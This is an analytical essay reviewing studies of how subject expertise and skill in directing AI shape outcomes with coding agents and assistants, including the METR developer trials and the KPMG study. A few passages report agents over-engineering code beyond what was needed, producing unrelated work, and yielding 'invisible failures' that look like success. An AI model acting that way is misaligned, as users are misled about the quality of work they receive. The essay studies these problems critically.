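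Abandonment is harder to interpret. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* took many of its examples from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of sessions with coding agents. *SWE-chat* examined the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings and found two common types of failure. In some, the agent produced work unrelated to the request, and in others the user interrupted before the agent could deliver anything useful. A user who interrupts may have given up, or may have noticed a mistake in the request and started again in a new session.

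*SWE-chat* also shows how difficult it is to infer knowledge from behaviour. It classifies users who keep a steady goal and meticulously correct the agent as "expert nitpickers". They were the most common type even in "vibe coding" sessions, where users leave the code to the agent, and accounted for 36.7% of those sessions. Many of these users may have been experts in what they wanted the software to do, but some may only have been particular about details.

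A transcript also doesn't show what happened afterwards. The accountant could thank the assistant in March for a script that passes its tests, and the script could still flag a dozen payments twice in April. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't observe whether anyone used the code or gained anything from it. It also sells Claude Code, and the finding that the product rewards knowledgeable staff rather than replacing them will appeal to businesses. That is a good reason to look for independent studies that measure knowledge directly.

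### Measuring knowledge separately

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students a quiz on the languages used to build web pages. The students then built a variant of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board, on which each player places two symbols per turn. Everyone received the full list of requirements. Some students, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

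Students with higher quiz scores built more accurate games with the chatbot but not with the agent, where nearly everyone did well. Higher quiz scores still predicted how well students understood their own code afterwards, whichever tool they had used.

This does not necessarily contradict the finding that expertise matters, because the quiz tested coding, which the accountant also lacked, and not subject knowledge like her understanding of reconciliation. Balepur and colleagues had also supplied the requirements, so most of the remaining work was implementing them. The result therefore supports the idea that agents substitute for coding skill, but it is less informative about work in which the user has to decide what the software should do. The groups were also small, and nearly everyone scored highly, which left little room for knowledge to make a difference.

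Knowledge of computer science mattered when people had to describe the software themselves. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026), 100 students looked at sample applications and wrote prompts for an agent to build them. They tried out the results and asked for changes, and a human grader scored the final versions. Computer science achievement and writing skill both predicted the scores, and computer science achievement still did after the researchers controlled for general cognitive ability.

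Thorgeirsson and colleagues measured knowledge separately from the prompts, which avoids the main weakness of the Claude Code study. Their results suggest that knowing the subject and writing well both help. Students had to work out from an example what information the agent needed, which may be why knowledge made a difference here but not in the tic-tac-toe experiment. This explanation is uncertain because the two studies also used different tasks and tools.

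Expertise can also make people finish less. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) studied 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science. They all used the same agent to take a test that a large American company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, even though they finished less as a result.

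A measure based on transcripts could easily miss this advantage. If a novice gets an invalid analysis that runs without errors, thanks the agent and leaves, the session could count as a verified success. Some features of the Claude Code study probably exaggerate the benefit of expertise, but its reliance on transcripts would hide part of that benefit. Twenty people are too few to tell how large the effect is.

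### Knowledge distance

People often use AI for work just outside their own field. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested how far AI can help them with this. The 2024 experiment took place at IG Group, a British financial trading company whose web analysts write investing articles for its website. According to Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, the participants were 12 web analysts, 26 marketing specialists and 40 technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists.

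Everyone in the experiment planned an article and then wrote it. The researchers randomly gave some of them the company's own AI tools. Graders at IG scored the results from 1 to 5. The table combines averages from Rand and from Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026).

| Group | Plan without AI | Plan with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
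| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

With AI, all three groups planned about equally well. The marketing specialists also wrote as well as the web analysts, but the technology specialists' writing scored about 13% lower. AI hardly changed the quality of the technology specialists' articles, which averaged about 3.4 with or without it. Across all the groups, AI cut the average writing time from 87 minutes to 22.

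Vendraminelli and colleagues explain the pattern by "knowledge distance", or how far a person's field is from the task. Rand compares it to learning a second instrument, where a clarinettist would find another woodwind easier than the violin. Marketing specialists had not written such articles before, but they knew what a good one looked like.

Interviews reported by Candelon and Bojinov (2026) in *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* suggest that the technologists went wrong by treating the article like technical documentation. They removed phrases meant to attract readers, cut the text below the best length for search engines, and deleted the lines that invited readers to act. One data scientist admitted adding "random stuff" to make the article sound more like marketing.

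But Harvard Business Review reports that many technologists pasted in what the AI had written. If the technologists spoiled good drafts by editing them, the company could have got better articles by leaving the AI's text alone. If they pasted in mediocre drafts, the marketing specialists must have improved theirs or asked the AI for something better. Grading a set of unedited AI articles would help to show which was more common.

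The study has other limitations. Only some of the 12 web analysts had AI, so the finding that marketing specialists matched them rests on very few people. The graders applied the company's own standards, but some investors might prefer the plainer articles. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign people to occupations, so technologists may differ from marketers in how much they care about writing, as well as in what they know about it.

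The AI in this experiment helped with judgement as well as execution. Planning an article involves framing and specification, and the AI gave outsiders nearly everything they lacked for that task. What Vendraminelli and colleagues call execution also included many small judgements about tone, emphasis and what readers would find appealing. Outsiders could more easily tell whether an outline was sensible than whether an opening line would work. Candelon and Bojinov expect the limit to shift as models improve, and the tools in this experiment are already two years old.

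The marketing specialists resemble the intermediate users of Claude Code, who did nearly as well as experts. In both studies, people with a working knowledge of the subject got most of the benefit, and those without it fell behind. Novices gained most in the customer-support studies, but the assistant there passed on the experts' habits along with its suggestions.

### A plan that the developer could not read

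Even a capable programmer can be a novice in the subject a task involves. Jochen Lillich, an experienced operations engineer, gives an example in Monospace Mentor's *AI can be a great help in doing the wrong thing well* (2026). Lillich was building a small interactive website with a coding agent and had just connected the site to Twitch, a live-streaming service. The agent proposed a follow-up task to make the connection more resilient. Lillich understood none of the task's description, which mentioned a "safe cleanup tombstone" and "operation fencing", but approved the plan because resilience sounded like a good thing.

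The first attempt took hours, and a separate AI review found too many flaws to save it. Lillich told the agent to try again in smaller steps. This time it produced a lot of code, with tests, that seemed to cover every conceivable fault, which was far more than a simple website needed. For example, the code could recover if Twitch issued an access token that the website then failed to store. After a day of work, Lillich asked the AI whether the code was useful enough to justify maintaining it, and the answer was, in effect, an emphatic no.

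Breaking the task into smaller steps is a standard way of managing an agent, and the second attempt did produce working code. But the mistake was in how the task was framed, and Lillich didn't know Twitch's systems well enough to see it in the plan. If Lillich had accepted the code at that point, the session might well have counted as a verified success because of the code's tests.

Lillich concluded that users need to understand what an agent intends to do before it starts, not just review the results. That doesn't necessarily require deep expertise in Twitch. A general sense of how complicated a small website should be was enough to prompt the useful question, though only after the agent had written the code.

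## AI fluency: skill in directing and checking AI

Lillich knew how to manage a coding agent but didn't understand Twitch. Other people know their subject and still get poor work out of an AI, which suggests that they lack AI fluency, the separate skill of directing and checking AI systems.

To show that skill in directing and checking AI exists, researchers have to compare the results of people who know a task equally well and use the same model. The same people also have to do better repeatedly, or the difference could be luck. Suppose two accountants understand reconciliation equally well. One uploads the March files and accepts the agent's list of discrepancies. The other first has the agent reconcile January, which she has already done by hand, and compares its list with hers. Knowing accounting well doesn't guarantee that someone will think of this check.

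### Junior staff who made the AI's work worse

In July 2026 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG and the University of Texas at Austin published a field study of 523 American staff who had been at KPMG for less than 18 months. According to KPMG's *AI is redefining career success. Empower your talent to thrive*, experienced managers designed tasks typical of junior work, such as analysing a company's finances, identifying risks and recommending what to do. Each person worked with an AI agent. The AI also did every task alone, which gave the researchers a baseline to compare with each person's report.

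The researchers also measured critical thinking, domain knowledge and AI literacy. The table summarises the results reported in the McCombs School of Business' *Shaping Early-Career Success in the Age of AI*, which is the university's own account.

| Result against the AI alone | Share of staff | Critical thinking, domain knowledge and AI literacy | How they worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 50.1% | High | Framed the problem for the agent, supplied frameworks from their field, refined the result over several rounds |
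| About the same | 25.8% | Lowest | Accepted the agent's work with little scrutiny |
| Worse | 24.1% | High | Criticised the agent's work, but often chased irrelevant issues or steered it the wrong way |

Nearly a quarter of the staff would therefore have done better by handing in the AI's report unread, even though they scored as high on all three measures as the people who beat the AI. In their Harvard Business Review article, quoted by HR Dive, the researchers conclude that the main difference "was how they worked with AI, not what they knew".

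The test of AI literacy didn't separate the best group from the worst, so knowing about AI is evidently different from using it well. A KPMG executive said that "fluency with the tools", apparently meaning familiarity with AI products, isn't what sets the top performers apart. The planning and checking that did set them apart are AI fluency as defined here.

The study is less conclusive than it sounds. In describing the method, KPMG doesn't say who or what graded the reports, or how close a report had to be to the AI's to count as a match. No technical paper appears to accompany the magazine article. The missing details matter because an AI's reports vary from one attempt to the next, so someone who handed in the agent's work unchanged could beat the baseline one day and fall below it the next. If the researchers sorted people by their results on a few tasks, luck would put some at the top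 and others at the bottom, and the two groups would then look the same on paper, as they did.

Luck wouldn't explain why the two groups also behaved differently. But the researchers judged behaviour from the same sessions, and it is easier to call a correction misdirected once a report has turned out badly. KPMG advises clients on training and redesigning jobs for AI, so it benefits from the conclusion that capable staff need coaching.

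An earlier study by the same two institutions, described in McCombs School of Business' *Behaviors Behind High‑Impact AI Use*, analysed 1.4 million interactions with AI over eight months in KPMG's back office. About 5% of users were consistently "sophisticated". They gave the model examples, set limits, asked it to explain how it reached an answer, and kept refining the result. McCombs calls them the most successful users, but the signals it lists are how often people return to AI, how persistently they refine its output, how ambitious their first requests are and how deliberately they choose tools. None of these shows that their work was better.

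### Ability alone and ability with AI

A better way to separate fluency from knowledge is to measure the same people with and without AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) did this using existing data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with either GPT-4o or a small Llama model.

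Working alone, people got 55.5% of questions right, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. People also improved on questions that the model couldn't answer by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers.

In simplified form, their statistical model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

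where p is the person's chance of answering correctly. Each person gets two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI. If these were really the same thing, a model with a single ability would predict people's answers just as well. The version with two abilities did clearly better on answers that the researchers had held back.

The correlation between ability alone and ability with AI was 0.34. Squaring it shows that ability alone predicted only about 12% of the variation in ability with AI. But most people had answered only three questions alone, which is very little to judge anyone by. Among those who had answered six, the correlation was 0.64, which raises the share to 41%, or 62% at the top of the margin of error. A separate ability to work with AI seems to exist, but it may be much smaller than the first figure suggests.

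AI partly substituted for being good at the questions oneself, which helped roughly half as much when people worked with AI. For example, an advantage that raises someone's chance of answering correctly from 50% to 73% when they work alone would raise it only from 50% to 61% with AI. Solo ability didn't fully predict how well people did with AI, and the remaining ability complemented the model, since it helped more on questions that the model tended to get right.

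That second result suggests that part of the skill is getting a good answer out of the model and recognising it. A skill that consisted mainly of catching the AI's mistakes would matter most where the model is weak. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that in cases where working with GPT-4o turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model's advice had usually been correct. KPMG's weakest group may have had the same problem.

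Riedl and Weidmann suggest that the skill consists partly of perspective-taking, or working out what information the AI has and what else it needs. They had language models rate people's prompts for signs of perspective-taking. The ratings predicted how well people did with AI, but didn't reliably predict how well they did alone. The AI's replies also tended to be better when a person showed more of these signs than usual.

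This may simply reflect how well users specify the problem. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that a prompt that supplies the missing context will get a better reply whether its writer thought about the AI's perspective or just happened to be thorough. The study also used old models and questions with one right answer. A current model would answer most such questions correctly by itself, so neither ability would improve the results much.

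Anand and Idan (2026) report a similar split between knowledge and skill with AI in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*. They asked 179 students, mostly engineers, to spend three days learning how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except language models. The ChatGPT group scored 56% on the final exam, compared with 48% for the others. The benefit didn't detectably depend on students' grades or earlier exam scores, but it was larger for those with more "AI Interaction Competence", meaning skill in prompting a model and checking its output.

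It isn't clear what this competence score measured. Anand and Idan list it among the students' self-assessments, but later write that they inferred it from behaviour rather than asking students about it. The exam was also about language models, so skill with AI was unusually hard to separate from knowledge of the topic.

### Practice, or the kind of people who stay?

If fluency is a skill, people should get better with practice. *Learning curves*, the March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026), compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded. The longer-standing users succeeded about five percentage points more often. The difference was about three points for conversations about the same narrow task, and about four after also controlling for the model, the type of use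 and the country.

People who had used Claude longer also went back and forth with it more and were less likely to hand over a task with a single instruction. This is consistent with learning from experience, but they may have been different from the start. Early adopters of a new technology are more likely to be programmers, for instance, and comparing similar tasks doesn't remove such differences between users.

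The other problem is that people who get poor results tend to leave. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 50% of their conversations and the other half in 70%, for an average of 60%. If three in five of the weaker users give up within six months, those who remain will average about 64%, a gain of four points even though nobody has learned anything. Anthropic mentions both explanations. To rule them out, it would have to follow the same people from their first week, including those who later quit, and see whether their success rate rose on comparable tasks.

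Even if practice explains the whole gain, the gain is modest compared with the gap in Anthropic's Claude Code study, where novices at the task were at least 13 points behind intermediate users. However, the two studies measured success differently.

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (January 2026) had Claude estimate the years of schooling needed to understand each prompt and each reply. The averages for prompts and replies were strongly correlated, at 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across US states. The researchers write that this "suggests that how humans prompt the AI determines how effective it can be". The report is sometimes taken as evidence that skilful prompts produce better answers.

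The correlation between the sophistication of countries' prompts and replies doesn't show that more sophisticated phrasing produces better replies. A question about protein folding and a good answer to it both need technical vocabulary. If one country's users ask more about biochemistry and another's ask more about football, the two averages will be correlated even if phrasing has no effect. Country averages can also hide what happens in individual conversations. And a reply that takes more education to read isn't necessarily better. Countries with more sophisticated prompts had lower success rates, perhaps because people there attempted harder tasks.

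Goedecke may still be right that Tao got better answers by sounding like an expert. Researchers could test this by asking an AI the same questions in plain and in technical language, and having specialists grade the replies for accuracy.

### Failures that leave no trace

Success rates can also mislead because people who attempt harder tasks fail more often. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 26,958 English conversations with ChatGPT from May 2023 to July 2025. These came from WildChat, a public collection whose contributors got free access in exchange for sharing their transcripts. Most of the results cover the 20,969 conversations that remained after Potts and Sudhof excluded two large groups of near-identical ones.

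Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the user's fluency in each conversation on a four-level scale, based on behaviour such as refining a request or questioning an answer. Other models then checked the conversations for signs of failure. They classified a failure as visible if the user's reaction showed that something had gone wrong, and as invisible if the conversation appeared to go well but the user did not get what they needed.

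| | Least fluent | Most fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Average complexity of the task, from 1 to 5 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Conversations with any failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of failures that were visible | 12% | 59% |
| Share of failures that were invisible | 86% | 22% |

Fluent users failed more often than less fluent users, but they attempted harder tasks. When Potts and Sudhof controlled for complexity, length and subject area, they found that more fluent conversations succeeded more often. Fluent users were also more likely to recover something useful after a failure.

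Whether fluent users miss fewer failures depends on how mixed cases are counted. Multiplying the figures shows that about 21% of the least fluent conversations contained a wholly invisible failure, compared with 14% of the most fluent ones. Including mixed cases changes these figures to 21% and 26%. Fluent users evidently notice a larger share of failures, but they may still miss as many because their conversations contain more of them.

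Some of the pattern follows from the definitions, because objecting to an answer both counts towards a user's fluency and makes the failure visible. Someone who notices a mistake but leaves without mentioning it looks the same as someone who never noticed. The newest model in the collection was GPT-4.1-mini, and newer models make fewer of the simpler mistakes.

In the KPMG study, the weakest group also questioned the AI's work, but questioning an answer helps only if the question is a good one. A rater who looked only for whether users pushed back might therefore have called this group fluent.

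### Can people learn it?

The most encouraging trial is *Training for Technology* (Chen and Bao, 2026), which gave 164 law students an exam on spotting the legal issues in a set of facts. Some had no AI, some could choose to use a language model, and some had the same choice after about ten minutes of training. Students with training scored 0.27 grade points (about a third of a letter grade) higher than those who had access without training. Access without training didn't improve scores.

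The training may not have made anyone more skilful, though. It raised the share of students who used AI from 26% to 41%, and Chen and Bao's best estimate is that the gain came mainly from this wider use. But if it all came from the extra 15% of students, they must have gained an average of about 1.8 grade points, nearly two letter grades, which seems too much. Perhaps students who would have used AI anyway also learned something, or chance inflated the result, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell.

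In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Microsoft researchers Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of AI training in an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. All of them had Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Half had standard training in its features, and the other half learned to treat it as a "thought partner", giving it context and feedback over several rounds. Everyone then wrote a plan for responding to concerns about AI at the company.

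A language model graded the plans out of 20. The thought-partner group averaged 18.1 and the standard group 17.3, a difference that could easily be chance. More of the thought-partner group got full marks (77% compared with 62%), but the researchers chose that comparison after seeing that most plans had reached the maximum. Over half of the thought-partner group handed in nothing, compared with 37% of the others, so those who finished may have been unusually keen. The two groups also worked at different times of day.

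Before this, the same employees had worked in pairs on another document. Pairs in the thought-partner group had to meet online, discuss the plan aloud and then have Copilot draft it from the transcript. The other pairs worked however they liked. The set procedure seems to have made the results worse. Pairs in the thought-partner group averaged 10.7 out of 22, compared with 15.6 for the rest, and 27% of them produced no document, compared with 4%. Many couldn't connect to their partner at all, but even the pairs that followed the procedure averaged only 12.5. The grading model also gave longer documents higher scores, which explains about a third of the difference. Still, telling people exactly how to use AI can evidently do more harm than good.

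Two other studies did not measure the quality of the work. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which 95 undergraduates revised construction engineering. Those who used AI with a structured framework for prompting scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on a later test than those who had only lecture slides. Those who used AI without guidance scored 0.09 higher. The students took the test without AI, so it measured how much engineering they had learned rather than how well they could work with AI.

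*Prompt Coach* (2026) tested an AI tutor that teaches software developers to write better prompts. Before the lessons, their prompts scored 80 out of 100 for clarity but only 51 for stating constraints and 53 for saying how to handle errors. Omissions like these hurt results most in the experiments on specification, so constraints and error handling are sensible things to teach. A language model set up in the same way as the tutor's own evaluator scored the prompts higher after the lessons, but higher scores don't necessarily mean better software.

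People can probably learn some of this skill quickly, since much of it consists of habits such as stating constraints and trying the agent on a case with a known answer. No trial here shows how long such lessons last, or whether they help with the long tasks that agents now do. The wider research isn't much help, because participants in most studies of people working with AI take part only once, as *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) points out, and so have little time to learn from mistakes. KPMG has launched a firm-wide training programme based on its study, and could learn a good deal about the training's effects by starting some offices six months before others.

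### What better software could replace

Some of what looks like a lack of skill is poor design. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) asked 31 people to think aloud while using two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Participants mostly completed the tasks, which were deliberately simple, but they often misjudged what the agents could do. The agents produced more messages than people could follow, gave them little choice in how to work together, acted as if users already trusted them, and failed to detect their own limits.

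An experienced user works around these problems by remembering what a particular agent is bad at and which of its messages to ignore. This takes skill, but the skill would lose its value if the agent stated its limits before starting and reported only what mattered. Those agents are more than a year old, and their successors have probably made some of this knowledge obsolete. The interviews in Project Deal similarly reduced the skill people needed to specify what they wanted, since they only had to answer Claude's questions.

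In an experiment, Anand and Idan gave some beginners a roadmap of the topics to study with ChatGPT, in a sensible order. These students averaged 45% on the exam, compared with 38% for beginners without the roadmap, and it seemed to help those with the least AI skill most. Both results are statistically weak. An extra hour of study a day made no difference, so the beginners seem to have needed guidance on what to study more than they needed extra time.

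It is harder to design software for people who steer a good agent the wrong way. The agent could resist bad corrections, but it would have to distinguish them from good ones. Suppose the accountant tells it not to match a £900 payment with a £900 invoice of the same date. This looks like a mistake, but she knows that the payment was a deposit for something else. If the agent refused, it would get in her way, though the same refusal would stop a confused trainee from making an error. It might do better to ask for a reason. The accountant could explain in a sentence, and the question might make the trainee realise that he had no reason for the change.

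## Why some experienced practitioners do worse with AI

The KPMG staff whose corrections made the AI's reports worse were new to their jobs, but AI can also slow down people who know their work extremely well. The best-known evidence comes from a trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. The AI tools it tested are long out of date, so it is a poor guide to how much AI helps today, but it is still useful because METR recorded in detail how experts lost time.

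### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

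Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, that they expected to finish within two hours. They estimated how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task, so the result couldn't influence how they defined the task or how hard they thought it was. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it disallowed.

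When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. In about 16% of the AI-allowed tasks with usable screen recordings, they didn't use AI. The trial therefore measured the effect of having AI available.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% longer to 39% longer, so a slowdown was likely but its size was very uncertain. A direct comparison of average times would have given 34%, because the coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

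log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + error

T is the time the task took, F is the developer's own forecast of the time without AI, and AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 otherwise. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so the estimated 19% increase corresponds to a β of about 0.17. The equation treats the effect as proportional, so on average a 30-minute task would take about 36 minutes with AI and a 120-minute task about 143 minutes.

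The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. A task that would have taken an hour without AI actually took about 71 minutes with it, but they thought it had taken 48. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting average cuts of 39% and 38%. The developers could tell which tasks would be long, and their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but they misjudged AI's effect on those times.

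### A time budget

An invented example shows how a fairly capable agent can cost an expert time. Suppose a developer who knows a codebase well needs 60 minutes to do a task alone. With an agent, she spends 15 minutes specifying the task, 10 waiting and 25 checking the result. There is a 40% chance that the check reveals problems that take another 50 minutes to repair. On average, she needs

15 + 10 + 25 + 0.4 × 50 = 70 minutes

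If the chance of a repair falls to 10%, the average falls to 55 minutes. She breaks even at 20%.

Suppose a developer who is new to the code would need 150 minutes alone. If he used the agent as efficiently as the expert, he would save 80 minutes even with the 40% chance of repair. More realistically, he would be slower at specifying and checking, and his vaguer instructions would lead to more repairs.

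| Minutes | Expert, 40% chance of repair | Expert, 10% chance of repair | Newcomer, 60% chance of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| Waiting | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Checking | 25 | 25 | 45 |
| Repairing, on average | 20 | 5 | 48 |
| Total with AI | 70 | 55 | 128 |
| Total alone | 60 | 60 | 150 |
| Effect of AI | 10 more | 5 fewer | 22 fewer |

The newcomer uses the agent less well at every stage but still gains more from it, because he is so slow without it. His gain is smaller than it appears if his 45-minute check misses a fault, because somebody else will have to repair it later.

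The budget also suggests how an expert could misjudge the effect of AI. At a 40% chance of repair, six tasks in ten take her 50 minutes, which is faster than working alone, and the other four take 100 minutes. If she remembers the typical task, she may believe that AI saves her time. But the minority of tasks that need repair probably doesn't explain the whole slowdown in the trial, because AI-allowed tasks took longer at nearly every point in the range, from the quickest to the slowest.

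Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes. They found some support for five, evidence against six, and nothing clear about the other nine. They warn that these findings are speculative, because 246 tasks are too few to divide into small groups.

### A fast baseline

Before each task, developers said how familiar they were with that type of work and whether they could do it from memory. AI seemed to slow them down more on the tasks they knew best. One developer, using a feature of the version-control system Git for the first time, thought AI had saved three hours. Another, who maintained a very specialised part of a project, didn't see how an agent could do better there.

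*From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) summarises three large field experiments in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks with an AI assistant, and those with less experience gained most. However, Becker and colleagues point out that people can complete more tasks by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Their own trial avoided this problem because the developers defined the tasks first.

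Experts already work quickly, which explains why they have little to gain from AI. It doesn't explain why some do worse with it, since an expert who works faster alone could ignore the tool.

### Knowledge that never reached the prompt

Developers in the trial often said that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the project. One compared it to a new contributor and complained that it made changes in the wrong places. Another explained that the team knew what data would pass through a piece of code, so it knew that one odd-looking line had to stay to keep the software compatible with older versions. An agent that doesn't know about that data may reasonably delete the line as clutter.

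The expert's request is underspecified in such cases, perhaps partly because of their expertise. People stop noticing things they have worked around for years. The accountant has never had to tell a colleague that the sales office enters refunds late, so she may not think to tell an agent. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes a study in which Kumar and colleagues watched 19 developers use Cursor and found that the main barrier to using the agent well was its lack of this sort of knowledge.

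The prompt isn't always to blame when an AI agent makes mistakes. One developer in METR's trial, the only active maintainer of a browser engine written in JavaScript, completed nine tasks with AI and ten without. When the developer asked for large numbers of tests, the agent didn't follow the project's conventions, such as linking each test to the bug it covered, even though the neighbouring folders were full of examples. A better model could have worked out these conventions from the files, but it still couldn't have worked out what was in customers' old data without access to that data.

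Writing such knowledge down takes time, but the developer has to do it only once. In the time budget, reducing the chance of repair from 40% to 10% saves 15 minutes per task, so a project guide that took two hours to write would save that much time after eight tasks. The browser maintainer considered writing standing instructions for the agent but decided that nine tasks were too few to justify it, which seems about right on these figures. Someone who works on the project every day could recover the two hours within a week or two.

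### Checking and repairing

The developers accepted less than 44% of the code that Cursor generated. Three quarters of them said they read every line, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded everything and solved it by hand.

The recordings show that when AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and about 4% waiting for it. If a task that would have taken 100 minutes took 119, that would be about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and about 5 of waiting, which is less than the extra 19 minutes. The developers also spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, so something else must have taken up time. They had to write prompts, and their screens were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time. The maintainer recalled agents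 getting stuck on trivial problems, such as putting file names in alphabetical order. When an agent went badly wrong, the maintainer had to start a new session and paste the same carefully written prompt back in.

### High standards

These projects have strict rules, and another developer usually reviews each change before it becomes part of the software. All the participants said they submitted only high-quality work. After review, they spent an average of 15 minutes on further changes to the AI-allowed tasks and 9 minutes on the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The finished code seemed about equally good in both groups of tasks. The developers apparently kept up their standards by spending more time, and some might have finished sooner with AI than without it if their standards had been lower.

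In a preliminary test, Becker and colleagues also gave tasks from some of these projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone. It often got the main function right but left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Later agents had similar problems. METR's *Notes* reported in March 2026 that maintainers of such projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests.

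Other experienced developers share this concern. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) surveyed 99 of them about using agents and counted 67 mentions of software quality and 35 of speed. The survey had first asked them to think about their general goals in development, which may have prompted them to mention quality. The browser maintainer noted that most of the agent's faults wouldn't have mattered in a small new project or a throwaway one.

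### Practice with the tool

The trial gives little evidence that unfamiliarity with Cursor slowed the developers down. Only 44% had used it before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Leaving out each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks made no real difference to the result, and there was no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use.

One developer had more than 50 hours of experience and worked faster with AI. Perhaps the skill takes that long to learn, but one person's results could have many explanations. Becker and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that developers who rely on AI become slower without it, which would make AI look more helpful than it is.

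The browser maintainer had hardly used coding agents before and still doubted that inexperience was to blame, because the agent was easy to learn. But the maintainer also concluded that it would have been better to write detailed descriptions of all nine tasks, run nine agents at once and review each result as it arrived. The trial had developers work on one task at a time with AI, so it can't show how much they would have gained by learning to run several agents at once.

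In the time budget, an expert who can do something else during the ten-minute wait needs only 60 minutes of her own time, even with a 40% chance of repair, which is no more than she would need working alone.

### Choosing what to delegate

Since nobody in the trial had to use AI, developers who knew when it would slow them down could have avoided most of the loss. Becker and colleagues therefore count overoptimism about AI among the likely causes. Some developers also said they used AI more than was productive because they were in an experiment, but their results did not clearly differ from those of developers who used it as they normally would.

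In the time budget, the expert can save time by choosing which tasks to delegate. Suppose she has ten tasks and can tell in advance which four would need repairs if the agent did them. She gives the agent the other six, which take 50 minutes each, and does the four herself in 60 minutes each. Her average is 54 minutes, compared with 60 if she delegates nothing and 70 if she delegates everything. Nobody can predict repairs perfectly, but even a rough idea of which tasks will need them would help.

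Experience gives people surprisingly little feedback on whether AI saves them time. The browser maintainer spent over four hours with AI on a performance problem that should have taken 30 minutes. It might have taken even longer without AI, but people can't check this by redoing a task, because they are already familiar with it the second time. One of the tasks done without AI took six minutes instead of the expected 20.

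People may also mistake ease for speed. One developer in the trial said that working with AI "felt like less effort". For the browser maintainer, getting the agent to write dozens of similar tests became a sort of game, which was more fun than writing them by hand but probably no faster. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. That would be reasonable for someone willing to spend a little more time on less tiring work, but most of them didn't realise the work was taking longer.

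### What has changed since

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others.

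METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate is 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference. METR writes these results as speedups of "-18%" and "-4%", which are easy to misread as slowdowns because the minus sign means less time.

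METR considers the data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, so the experiment left out tasks on which AI would save 90% of the time. Other problems are harder to interpret. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, found it difficult to say how long a task had taken.

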